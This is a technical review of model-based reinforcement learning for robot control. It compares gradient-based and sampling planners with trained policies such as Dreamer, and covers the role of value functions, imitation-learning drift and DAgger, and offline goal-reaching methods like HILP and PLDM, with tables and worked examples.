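Adding a value function might still help an agent with an imperfect model. Hansen and colleagues used a version of MPPI to plan only five actions ahead and a learned value function to estimate the return after that. At 100,000 steps, their agent scored 943 on finger spin and 577 on walker walk, but only 222 on cheetah run. The value function may help by allowing shorter rollouts, which give prediction errors less time to build up. But their agent also learned its world model differently and took some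 of its sample plans from a policy, so the value function may not explain all of the results.

The shortage of data is a more likely explanation. After 1,000 episodes, ten times as many as in the 2023 comparison, Hafner and colleagues' PlaNet scored 951 on walker walk and 662 on cheetah run. It still used CEM, a 12-action horizon and no value function. Those scores are close to what CEM achieved in the true simulator, so most of PlaNet's early weakness on these tasks probably came from a poor world model. Grad-MPC learned the same kind of model from the same small number of steps, so it may have had the same problem.

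Grad-MPC may also have collected less useful data. When Hafner and colleagues replaced planned data collection with random actions, PlaNet did worse on every task, and it needed the planned data to succeed on cart-pole, finger spin and walker walk. An agent that never gets its walker upright has few examples of walking to learn from. A weak planner can therefore lead to a weak model, which makes later plans worse. Since Grad-MPC replaced CEM during training too, its final scores reflect both its search and the data it collected.

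The 2023 paper doesn't report two measurements that would have helped to separate these causes. Running Grad-MPC and CEM on the same trained world model would have removed any difference in their data. Comparing each plan's predicted reward with the reward it earned would have revealed model exploitation, which Henaff and colleagues had found in a gradient planner six years earlier. Spieler and Behnke note that the 2023 paper doesn't analyse the causes of its weaker gradient results in detail. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' toy world remains the cleaner demonstration of local minima.

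## Dreamer: why a trained policy improves with data

The 2023 paper predicted that policies would overtake gradient planners as data grew, but it compared the two only at 100,000 steps. Dreamer, the policy-based agent in that comparison, suits a longer test because its world model is much like Grad-MPC's. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept PlaNet's world model and replaced the planner with two networks, a policy and a value function.

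### Training on imagined rollouts

Dreamer collects data in the same way as PlaNet, except that the policy chooses the actions. Between episodes it makes 100 training updates, each of which works as follows:

1. Draw 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps and use them to improve the world model.
2. Take the latent state at each of those 2,500 steps as a starting point.
3. Roll the world model forward 15 steps from each starting point, with the policy choosing every action.
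4. Predict the reward and the value of every state along the way, and combine them into an estimate of the return.
5. Adjust the policy's weights to raise these estimates, keeping the world model fixed.
6. Adjust the value function's weights to bring its predictions closer to the estimates.

Hafner and colleagues call these rollouts imagined, because the real environment plays no part in them after the starting state.

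The estimate in step 4 has to cover rewards that arrive after the 15 steps. A k-step estimate adds up k predicted rewards and uses the value function v for everything later:

V_k(s_t) = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) r_{t+k−1} + γ^k v(s_{t+k})

With a small k, the estimate depends heavily on the value function, which is poor early in training. With a large k, it depends on a long rollout, in which prediction errors build up. Dreamer averages the estimates for every k up to the horizon H, and the result is the λ-return:

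V_λ(s_t) = (1 − λ)(V_1 + λV_2 + … + λ^(H−2) V_{H−1}) + λ^(H−1) V_H

Dreamer uses λ = 0.95 and H = 15, so the one-step estimate gets a weight of 0.05 and the 15-step estimate gets 0.49. The policy, with weights φ, and the value function, with weights ψ, then have these objectives:

max over φ: E[Σ V_λ(s_τ)]

min over ψ: E[Σ ½(v_ψ(s_τ) − V_λ(s_τ))²]

Both sums run over the states in a rollout. The discount γ is 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away has 0.37 times the weight of an immediate one, whereas Grad-MPC's plans end after 12 decisions.

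### The planner's gradient, applied to shared weights

Dreamer's policy outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each action, and the agent draws the action as

a_t = tanh(μ_φ(s_t) + σ_φ(s_t)ε_t)

where ε_t is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Because the randomness enters as a separate input, the chain rule can still connect the action to the weights.

Let J be the estimated return of one rollout. Like a gradient planner, Dreamer backpropagates through the world model to find how J changes with each action. It then applies the chain rule once more to find how to change the policy's weights:

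∇_φ J = Σ_t (∂a_t/∂φ)ᵀ (dJ/da_t)

Each update averages this gradient over the 2,500 starting points. The term dJ/da_t differs slightly from a planner's because a planner holds later actions fixed when it changes an earlier one, while Dreamer's policy chooses later actions from the changed states.

Dreamer and a gradient-based planner multiply the same chain of Jacobians, so Dreamer's gradients can also vanish or explode. Short rollouts limit the problem, and Dreamer scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds 100. But the original Dreamer doesn't compute gradients in a special way that would explain why it does better than a planner.

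Later versions of Dreamer train the policy differently. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3 (*Nature*, 2025) as using zeroth-order gradients, which means that training makes imagined actions more likely when they lead to better returns than expected, without differentiating through the world model. Dreamer 4 (2025) learns from recorded data alone, and its policy update uses only whether each imagined return was above or below the expected one. The comparisons below use the original Dreamer.

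### Longer comparisons

Spieler and Behnke's learning curves for Dreamer and PlaNet extend to a million environment steps, ten times as many as in the 2023 comparison, and Grad-MPC presumably trained for the same number. The scores are averages over three training runs, with ten test episodes per run. In the acrobot task, the agent swings up a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. In hopper hop, a one-legged body has to hop forward.

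| Agent | Acrobot swing-up | Cheetah run | Hopper hop | Walker run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (policy) | 134 ± 91 | 751 ± 111 | 182 ± 43 | 575 ± 33 |
| Grad-MPC (gradients) | 7 ± 18 | 438 ± 81 | 3 ± 5 | 382 ± 35 |
| PlaNet (CEM) | 7 ± 18 | 535 ± 70 | 1 ± 4 | 228 ± 149 |

Dreamer leads on every task. In the 2023 comparison, it led Grad-MPC on Cheetah run by 51 points after 100,000 steps. Here it leads by 313. Both agents improved with data, but the policy improved much more, as the 2023 paper predicted. The two experiments used different code, so their gaps are only roughly comparable. Spieler and Behnke also gave Grad-MPC ten rounds of gradient updates per decision, compared with 40 in 2023.

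The table supports the prediction better than it supports the 2023 explanation. PlaNet searches with CEM and does no better than Grad-MPC on acrobot or hopper, so a problem specific to gradient descent can't be the main cause there. Both planners look only 12 actions ahead (24 simulator steps in these tests), and neither has a value function.

Hafner and colleagues had already compared Dreamer with PlaNet on 20 tasks. After five million steps, Dreamer averaged 823 and PlaNet 333. The best agent without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million steps. PlaNet scored almost as well as Dreamer where the agent mostly has to react to its current state, as in walker walk (945 against 962). It scored far lower than Dreamer on acrobot (3 against 365) and on a version of cart-pole swing-up with sparse rewards (less than 1 against 812).

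The rerun of PlaNet may have been at a disadvantage. It repeated each action for two simulator steps on every task, whereas the original settings for cart-pole repeated each action for eight, so a plan with the same number of actions covered a quarter of the time. On ordinary cart-pole swing-up, it scored 313 after five million steps, lower than the 563 that the 2023 paper lists for PlaNet after 100,000. The shorter time covered by its plans is a likely reason.

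### How a value function removes the trap

A cost based on the remaining route would free the agent stuck at the wall in the earlier example. The table compares it with the straight-line distance as the agent climbs to the top corner:

| Height on the wall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the goal | 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Length of the remaining route | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

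With the second cost, even a planner that looks only one step ahead would climb.

A value function has to learn the second row from experience. Suppose the recorded data include a state near the corner. Imagined rollouts from there can reach the goal, so training raises the value of that state. A rollout that starts lower down then gets credit for reaching the corner, even if it ends before the goal. Repeated updates can pass this credit back down the wall much farther than the length of one rollout.

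Hafner and colleagues tested the effect of the value function by training a policy on the same kind of imagined rollouts without one. Like PlaNet, this policy was shortsighted and succeeded only on reactive tasks such as walking. With a horizon of 20, full Dreamer beat both this policy and PlaNet on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four. It also worked well over a wider range of horizons. This is the strongest evidence for any of the reasons considered here. It implies that having a policy isn't enough, and that much of Dreamer's advantage on long tasks comes from the value function, which a planner could use too.

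However, Dreamer's value function doesn't always remove the trap, because it estimates the return that the current policy would earn. If the policy pushes into the wall from every state, climbing will look no better than before, even when the value function is accurate. The value function can help only after some rollouts get past the corner, which is one reason more varied data helps.

Spieler and Behnke found a similar limitation in TD-MPC2, a successor to the value-based planner of Hansen, Wang and Su. They trained one version without its planner on a task in which a simulated dog has to run, then used its value functions to rate trajectories from a much better policy. The predictions were far too low and nearly the same for every trajectory, probably because the agent had never reached such good states. The errors were much smaller when the planner had helped to collect the data.

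### What shared weights add

A policy uses the same weights in every state, so an improvement in one state can change its action in another. This may carry it past a barrier that would stop a planner. To see how, take the earlier cost with two valleys and let its tilt b depend on the state:

C(a) = (a² − 1)² + ba

Suppose b is 0.3 in a hard state, as in the original example, and 3 in an easy one. The worse local minimum exists only when b is below about 1.54, so the easy state has a single minimum. In the hard state, a planner that starts at a = 1 gets stuck near a = 0.96, where the cost function is 0.29.

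The simplest possible policy has one weight and gives the same action in both states. The average cost has a tilt of 1.65, and at that tilt there is no barrier, so gradient descent moves the action from 1 to about −1.16. In the hard state, that action has a cost of −0.22, far better than the stuck planner's 0.29 but slightly worse than the best possible cost of −0.31. A policy with more weights could then adjust its action in each state separately.

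Sharing weights can also spread a bad answer. If the easy state had a tilt of −3, descent from the same starting point would keep the action on the wrong side in the hard state. Georgiev and colleagues found a practical limit of this kind. Their method worked well with a separate policy for each task, but a single policy for all the tasks did poorly. The Dreamer experiments don't isolate the effect of shared weights, so its contribution to the scores is unknown.

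Shared weights also let a policy build on earlier optimisation. With Dreamer's settings, each update uses 2,500 × 15 = 37,500 imagined steps. Training for a million environment steps takes about 1,000 episodes with 100 updates each, or about 3.75 billion imagined steps in total. Spieler and Behnke's version of Grad-MPC uses 120,000 imagined steps for one decision.

Over a run of a million environment steps, though, Grad-MPC makes about 500,000 decisions and predicts 60 billion steps, 16 times Dreamer's total. But it starts each decision from new random plans and discards what it found for the last one. Dreamer's policy does better with less computation because it keeps what it learned from earlier computation. Dreamer also trains faster, with Hafner and colleagues reporting about 3 hours per million steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

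How much a single decision's search can miss is clear from Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*. They ran CEM with the true simulator and the true reward, so model error played no part. The planner had 2,000 samples and a horizon of 30 steps, but no value function. The table gives scores for walking forward:

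| Method | Four-legged ant (8 joints) | Small humanoid robot (20 joints) |
|---|---|---|
| CEM from random actions | 780 | 13 |
| Trained network alone | 615 | 277 |
| CEM starting from the network's actions | 1,291 | 187 |
| Near-optimal agent | about 1,580 | about 480 |

The network had learned from a successful agent's recorded behaviour, without seeing which task the agent was doing. Random search beat it on the ant but achieved almost nothing on the humanoid, even with perfect predictions. Byravan and colleagues attribute such failures to the large action space, the limited computing budget and the finite horizon. Adding planning to the network's suggestions helped greatly on the ant but lowered the score on the humanoid.

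### Noise and the space of policy weights

Random noise in a policy's actions can remove a local minimum. If the agent adds normally distributed noise with spread σ to its action, the objective becomes an average over nearby actions. For the original two-valley cost, this average is

(a² − 1)² + 0.3a + 6σ²a² + a constant

The new term fills in the valleys, and once σ exceeds about 0.47, only one remains. At σ = 0.5, its lowest point is at a = −0.61, on the better side. Gradient descent can reach that point from anywhere, and if the noise then shrinks gradually, the action can follow the valley towards −1.04.

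Dreamer samples its actions randomly during imagined rollouts, so its training includes this kind of smoothing. But *Dream to Control* doesn't vary the noise to measure its benefit. A planner could get the same smoothing by averaging its objective over several noisy copies of each plan.

In *Exploring Model-based Planning with Policy Networks*, Wang and Ba (2019) proposed another reason why policies may be easier to optimise. They suspected that the reward surface is smoother when a search varies a network's weights than when it varies the actions directly. Their agent, POPLIN, has two versions. In the first, a policy proposes a plan and CEM adds noise to its actions. In the second, CEM adds noise to the policy's weights, and the planner rolls out each altered policy through the world model to produce a plan.

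The table shows average rewards over four training runs. PETS, the baseline, runs CEM over actions without a policy. These tasks come from a different collection, so the scores don't run from 0 to 1,000.

| Task | Search over weights | Search over actions, from a policy | PETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 12,228 | 4,651 | 4,205 |
| Ant | 2,330 | 1,148 | 1,166 |
| Hopper | 2,055 | 203 | 115 |
| Swimmer | 334 | 345 | 326 |

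Starting the search from a policy's actions made little difference on the harder tasks, but searching over the policy's weights helped a lot. A network has far more weights than a plan has actions, so a smaller search space can't explain the result. When Wang and Ba plotted the candidate plans in two dimensions, PETS's plans stayed near where they started, while POPLIN's moved towards higher rewards.

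The experiment supports the idea that weight space is better to search, but it is less certain that smoothness is the reason. A two-dimensional plot can hide barriers or routes in the other dimensions. Changing the weights also changes a plan's actions together, in ways that depend on the state, and this coordination may help whether or not the surface is smooth. Since POPLIN uses CEM rather than gradient descent, the results don't directly show that gradient descent gets stuck less often in weight space.

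Wang and Ba also say that POPLIN learns faster at first, but agents without a world model eventually overtake it. Evidently, planners that don't use gradients can also fall behind as data accumulates.

### Smooth world models

More data usually makes a world model more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't make its gradients useful. Georgiev and colleagues demonstrated this with a ball thrown at a wall. The task is to choose the angle that sends the ball farthest. The ball sticks if it hits the wall, so the distance jumps at the angle where the ball just clears the top. They trained two small networks to predict the distance and used each one's gradients to choose an angle. The second network included SimNorm, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and makes each group sum to 1. This tends to smooth the predictions.

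| Function used for the search | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best result |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0 | 16.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Network with SimNorm | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The less accurate network led to a much better angle. Descent on the ordinary network stopped at a local minimum, and descent on the true function did no better. This example uses only one starting angle, but the researchers saw the same pattern when they trained policies for a simulated ant. World models with less smoothing had lower prediction errors, and the policies trained on them learned faster at first but levelled off at lower rewards.

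Their full method, PWM, trains a world model on recorded data and then trains a policy by backpropagating through it, much as the original Dreamer did. On five movement tasks, PWM earned more reward overall than SHAC, a similar method that uses the true simulator's gradients, but it did worse on the task with the most action dimensions. When the researchers stiffened the contacts in a hopping task, SHAC's reward fell by 48%, while PWM's hardly changed. This fits Bharadhwaj and colleagues' finding that stiff obstacles can trap gradient descent even when the dynamics are exact.

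PWM also earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2 on a set of 80 tasks, without planning at decision time. PWM had one advantage in this comparison, because it trained a separate policy for each task, in about ten minutes each, while TD-MPC2 used a single agent for all 80.

A smoother model isn't always better, since a model that predicted the same outcome for every action would be perfectly smooth but useless. PWM's policies also needed a better-trained world model than TD-MPC2's did to earn high rewards. Smoothing the model is a way to reduce local minima, and it should help a gradient planner for the same reason that it helps policy training.

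### Copying a planner into a policy

A policy can also learn from a planner's decisions. Henaff and colleagues took states from the data that had trained their world model, ran their grid planner from each one, and trained a policy to copy the resulting actions. This required no new experience in the environment.

Byravan and colleagues report that they copied a planner into a policy without any loss of performance on their walking and posing tasks. During training, a policy proposed actions, a planner improved them, and the policy learned from the results. Its objective combined two terms:

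J = αJ_RL + βJ_copy, with J_copy = E[log π(a | s)]

The copying term makes recorded actions more likely, and the reinforcement learning term does the same for actions with high estimated returns. Copying alone can settle on poor behaviour if the planner finds no improvement on the policy's proposals. Reinforcement learning alone, on data the planner collected, produced policies that didn't work reliably without the planner. The planner also depended on the policy's proposals, so the result doesn't mean that a policy can learn to match every planner.

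*Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (2023) reports that its distilled policy learned faster than PETS and POPLIN and performed better at the end of training. All three used the same world-model architecture, so differences in the model are a less likely explanation for the gap.

Copying can fail when the planner has several good answers. A common training method minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the planner's, and the best single answer under that rule is the average. On the two-valley cost, a gradient planner with a random start ends near −1.04 with probability 0.53 and near 0.96 otherwise. The average is

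0.53 × (−1.04) + 0.47 × 0.96 ≈ −0.10

This action has a cost of about 0.95, compared with −0.31 and 0.29 in the valleys, so the policy would do worse than a planner that ends in the wrong valley. Wang and Ba describe the same problem with a robot arm that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, where the average of the two routes goes into the obstacle.

Giving more weight to better answers helps in the first case. If each copied action is weighted by exp(−C/0.1), the better valley outweighs the worse one by more than 400 to 1, and the average moves to about −1.03. Byravan and colleagues use a similar weighting in their reinforcement learning term, but apply it to actions drawn from the policy. Weighting doesn't help with the obstacle if both routes are equally good.

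A multimodal policy can represent both routes because its distribution over actions has more than one peak. A mixture policy gives each route its own peak and a probability, and the agent samples one of them. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it in steps into an action, so different noise can lead to different routes. In a third approach, Wang and Ba trained a second network to distinguish the policy's actions from the planner's. The policy is trained to make the two harder to tell apart, and an average of the routes would be easy to detect because the planner never chooses it.

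The planner MPPI may also end up between two good routes, because it averages its sampled plans. *ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual single-peaked MPPI in a Dreamer-style world model because long rollouts often have several good continuations.

Dreamer largely avoids the averaging problem because it trains the policy to maximise predicted return rather than to copy answers. At a = −0.10 the slope of the two-valley cost is about 0.7, so gradient descent would move the action towards the better valley.

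### The amortisation gap and other limits

Even a well-trained policy may not give the best action in every state. The shortfall is the amortisation gap:

gap(s) = C(π(s); s) − min over a of C(a; s)

The one-weight policy above has a gap of a little under 0.1 in the hard state because it compromises between two states. A larger network, longer training or further optimisation at decision time can reduce the gap. POPLIN does the last of these by searching over weights, which Amos describes as adapting an amortised policy's parameters to the current state.

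Spieler and Behnke compared two agents, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, with and without their planners. Both agents plan three actions ahead with MPPI, take some of their sample plans from a policy, and use a value function to estimate rewards after those three actions. TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions that the value function rates highly, while BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner. Each row shows an average over eight tasks. HumanoidBench tests a humanoid controlled by 61 numbers per action, and Meta-World tests a robot arm.

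| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2, policy only | BMPC | BMPC, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite (score) | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| HumanoidBench (score) | 761 | 224 | 769 | 428 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

TD-MPC2 depends heavily on its planner: without it, the score on humanoid walk falls from 899 to 142. BMPC's policy does almost as well as its planner on the Control Suite, so a policy network can evidently represent most of what the planner finds there, and the training method matters a great deal. On HumanoidBench, the gap between BMPC's policy and its planner remains large, though a single reaching task accounts for about three-quarters of it. On Meta-World, BMPC did better without the planner, but those success rates are rough because each task had only three training runs.

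These differences compare rewards in the environment, not the cost that the planner minimises, so they don't measure the amortisation gap alone. Errors in the world model or the value function can make the planner's actions earn less reward than the policy's, as may have happened on Meta-World.

Training a policy is also a non-convex optimisation problem, so it can get stuck in a local optimum. A policy that has learned to push against a wall may need a large, coordinated change in its weights before it finds the detour, and more data doesn't guarantee that it will find it. After five million steps, Dreamer scored 499 on finger spin, almost the same as PlaNet's 495. The best agent without a world model reached 986 with 20 times as much data.

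DreamerV3 is even weaker at controlling larger bodies. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, it scored 2 on humanoid walk and 47 on dog walk, whereas TD-MPC2 with its planner scored 899 and 933. A policy trained in a world model can therefore remain far behind a planner that uses a value function and a policy to guide its search. The scores alone don't show whether DreamerV3 was stuck in a local optimum, had a poor world model or had explored too little.

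## Policies off their training trajectories: imitation drift and a 23-dataset comparison

Dreamer's policy improved on the tasks it trained for as it got more data. The 2023 researchers also worried that a policy's errors would accumulate once it drifted into unfamiliar states. That problem is easiest to analyse in a policy that copies an expert's recorded actions.

### How small errors build up

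Suppose such a policy has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong action at each step of a 100-step run. If it recovers immediately after each mistake, the mistake affects only one step, and the expected number of bad steps is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

If it never recovers, it is astray at step t whenever it has made a mistake at or before that step, which has probability 1 − 0.99^t. The expected number of steps astray is then

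(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

A policy that takes ten steps to recover spends about 9 steps astray. The table shows how the two extreme cases change with the error rate and the length of the run:

| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps in the run | Steps astray with instant recovery | Steps astray with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 114 |
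| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

When mistakes are rare, a policy that never recovers from one is off course for about εT²/2 steps, where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps in the run. Doubling the length of the run therefore almost quadruples that number.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

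J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, π is the copied policy and π* is the expert. ε is the probability that π disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits. The bound describes the worst case and can be very loose. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it allows an extra cost of 100, which is the largest possible total cost, so it guarantees nothing.

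A second bound takes recovery into account:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

In this version, ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But the policy has to learn what the expert would do in the states the policy visits, and ordinary imitation provides no examples of them.

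### Training on the policy's own mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' way of collecting those examples:

1. Record the expert and train a policy to copy it.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the earlier data, and train a new policy on all of it.
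5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best on separate test runs.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. When the policy learned only from the person's laps, more data didn't reduce the number of falls. Those laps were nearly all alike, so the policy didn't learn how to recover from its mistakes. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never fell.

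In a second test, the expert was a planner that could simulate the game Super Mario Bros. exactly. A policy that copied the planner's recorded runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and its runs contained no examples of escaping. Again, more of the same data didn't help. DAgger added the stuck positions to the training data, and later policies learned to get free. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units through stages about 4,250 units long.

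These results qualify the 2023 claim that learned policies outperform planners given enough data, because a policy can be trained on many recordings and still lack examples of the states in which it will have to act.

They also suggest a practical way to train a policy to imitate a planner. A planner can label thousands of unfamiliar states with actions, which a person may not be able to do. But if the planner uses a learned world model, the quality of those actions depends on how accurate the model is in those states.

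Drift causes less trouble when earlier outputs have little effect on later inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained a system to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using an image of each letter and its prediction for the previous letter. DAgger raised its accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### Revisions to the theory

The T² bound suggests that long tasks need far more demonstrations than short ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this is often too pessimistic. They analysed a version of behaviour cloning (copying an expert's recorded actions) that minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) over the recorded states and actions. This loss is large whenever the policy gives a low probability to an action the expert took.

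The reason is simplest when the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose that training chooses among N possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks one that matches every action in n complete trajectories. With high probability, the chance that this policy departs from the expert anywhere in a new trajectory is at most about (log N)/n. A departure can lose at most R, the largest possible total reward, so

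expected loss ≲ R (log N)/n

With 1,000 possible policies and 700 trajectories, the expected loss is about 1% of R, however many steps a trajectory has. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, so the loss grows linearly with trajectory length rather than quadratically.

This result assumes that the agent uses the same policy at every step, as a neural network with shared weights normally does. If each step has its own policy, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the expert chooses actions at random, unless the task makes mistakes easy enough to recover from. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. In both, the policy's loss relative to the expert didn't grow with the length of the run.

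Continuous actions make the matching argument harder to apply, because a network almost never reproduces an expert's numbers exactly. Suppose that an agent's distance from the expert's path grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step unless something corrects it. The expert's correction removes 0.2 times the distance, leaving a factor of 0.9. If the recorded runs stay exactly on the path, they contain no corrections, so a policy can fit them without learning to make any. If its actions are also wrong by 0.01 at each step, its distance from the path after 100 steps is

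0.01 × (1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 1,378

With the expert's correction, the same small errors would never add up to more than 0.1.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), by Simchowitz and colleagues, proves that this kind of exponential growth is unavoidable in general if the system may be unstable and the policy learns only from fixed recordings. It can occur even in a stable system, one that would settle down by itself, because a policy that corrects in the wrong direction can make the system unstable. For stable systems, the proof of exponential growth covers policies with simple randomness whose average action changes smoothly with the state. More flexible policies, including multimodal ones, either have the same problem or improve more slowly with data than their errors in the expert's states would suggest.

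These theorems are worst-case results. They show that some apparently easy problems are very hard for imitation learning, but not how common such problems are. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also has continuous actions, but its policy performed well on longer runs.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues from these results that changing the learning procedure isn't enough. The first remedy in its title, action chunking, changes the policy's output to a sequence of several actions, which the agent executes before the policy sees a new state. In a stable system, this presumably gives the policy fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. The second, exploratory data collection, changes the recordings to include departures from the expert's usual path.

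Some policies, such as Dreamer's, train on their own imagined rollouts instead of by imitation, so they practice in the states their actions lead to. A planner that replans has a different advantage, since it starts each search from the state the agent has actually reached. But its world model may predict badly there, so a fair test has to give planners and policies the same data and then change the situation.

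### Five policies and a planner on the same data

Two of the 2023 researchers, Sobal and LeCun, later took part in such a test. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared five policy methods with one planner on 23 datasets. The data consisted of recorded states and actions, with no rewards. All six methods had to learn from these recordings without collecting more. These are the policy methods:

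| Method | How it learns |
|---|---|
| GCBC | Copies recorded actions, treating a later state in the same trajectory as the goal |
| GCIQL | Learns a value function for reaching goals, then uses it to train a policy |
| HIQL | Learns one value function and two policies, one to choose subgoals and one to reach them |
| CRL | Learns which goals are reachable from which states, then trains a policy on those estimates |
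| HILP | Learns a map in which distance reflects travel time, then trains a policy to move in any direction on it |

The planner, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), learns an encoder and a predictor together. The encoder could collapse, giving every image the same latent state and making prediction trivial. To prevent this, PLDM's training also rewards latent states that vary across images and over time. Another network infers the action from two successive latent states, which encourages the encoder to keep information about movement.

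PLDM's planning cost adds up the distance to the goal at every predicted step:

C(a) = ‖ẑ₁ − z_goal‖ + ‖ẑ₂ − z_goal‖ + … + ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖

It minimises this cost with MPPI, using 500 sampled plans.

The first test environment, Two-Rooms, is a 64-by-64-pixel image of two rooms joined by one door. The agent is a point that moves up to 2.45 pixels per step, and it has 200 steps to reach a goal in the other room. The good-quality data contain 3 million steps in trajectories of about 90 steps. The agent picked a random direction at the start of each trajectory and kept roughly to it, with no expert involved. About 35% of the trajectories passed through the door.

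In another dataset of the same size, every trajectory stayed within one room. To succeed after training on it, a method needs trajectory stitching, which means combining parts of different recordings into a route that none of them covers. The table gives average success rates, in percent, over three training runs:

| Method | Good-quality data | No trajectories through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
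| HIQL | 96.4 ± 3.0 | 26.3 ± 13.8 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 ± 0.9 | 22.0 ± 4.1 |
| CRL | 89.3 ± 1.2 | 14.7 ± 7.0 |
| GCBC | 86.0 ± 4.5 | 8.4 ± 3.7 |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6 ± 4.4 | 34.4 ± 5.9 |

With good data, every policy beat the planner, PLDM. This supports the 2023 prediction, but PLDM doesn't search with gradients, so it can't have lost by getting stuck in gradient descent. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM benefits less from good trajectories because it learns how the agent moves, not how to reach goals. Its planning objective may also have led it to choose poor actions, as the distance between image encodings did in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's doorway test. Sobal and colleagues didn't try another objective with the same trained model, so the cause of PLDM's failures is uncertain.

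Without trajectories through the door, four of the policies did much worse. During training, they had only seen goals in the same room as the agent, so a goal in the other room was outside their training distribution. PLDM's success rate also fell by more than half, and its lead over HIQL is small given how much HIQL's training runs varied. The final abstract of *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* describes the planner's stitching as comparable to that of the leading policy methods. That description fits HIQL's score but not HILP's.

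### Why HILP could cross the doorway

Park, Kreiman and Levine introduced HILP in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024). It first trains an encoder φ so that the distance between two encoded states is proportional to the number of steps between them:

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ ∝ steps from s to g

It then trains a policy to move in any direction z on this map. The policy's reward for going from state s to state s′ is the progress it makes in that direction:

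r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

To reach a goal, the agent points z from its present position on the map towards the goal's position.

The earlier wall example shows how this can take an agent around an obstacle. The corner is 4 steps from (3, 0), and the goal is 5 steps from the corner and 9 steps from (3, 0). Since 4 + 5 = 9, the three points must lie on a straight line on the map, with the corner in the middle. An agent that heads straight for the goal on the map will therefore move up along the wall to the corner in the real environment. HILP's map thus gives the same information as the length of the remaining route.

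HILP is an exception among the five policies because its policy receives only a direction instead of a distant goal. Short trajectories within one room can include movement in every direction, so even when the goal is in the other room, the policy can receive a direction it saw in training.

This explanation is incomplete because it depends on the map placing the two rooms correctly. No trajectory crossed the doorway, so the data contained no direct evidence of how many steps separated the rooms. The encoder may have joined them because images of the agent just before and just after the doorway look almost the same. Sobal and colleagues credit the structure of the latent space, but they don't test how it formed. The same generalisation could fail elsewhere, for example by placing points on opposite sides of a solid wall close together.

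Some layouts also have no exact map of this kind. For example, if four rooms form a ring, each is one step from its neighbours and two steps from the room opposite. An exact map would have to put both neighbours of a room halfway between it and the room opposite, which would put them in the same place even though they are two steps apart. An approximate map may still be good enough for control, and HILP succeeded in a more complicated maze after training there.

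Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, where a learned network largely replaced the planner. Their result held against CEM, MPPI and gradient-based planners. They argue that a well-structured latent space already contains much of what a planner would otherwise have to search for, and HILP's results in Two-Rooms fit that view.

### Small, short and random datasets

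Sobal and colleagues next changed one property of the Two-Rooms data at a time. When they reduced the amount of data, PLDM was the most data-efficient method. It succeeded in almost half the trials after training on only a few thousand steps, or a few dozen trajectories. HILP needed more data than the other policies, though it reached a perfect success rate with enough data.

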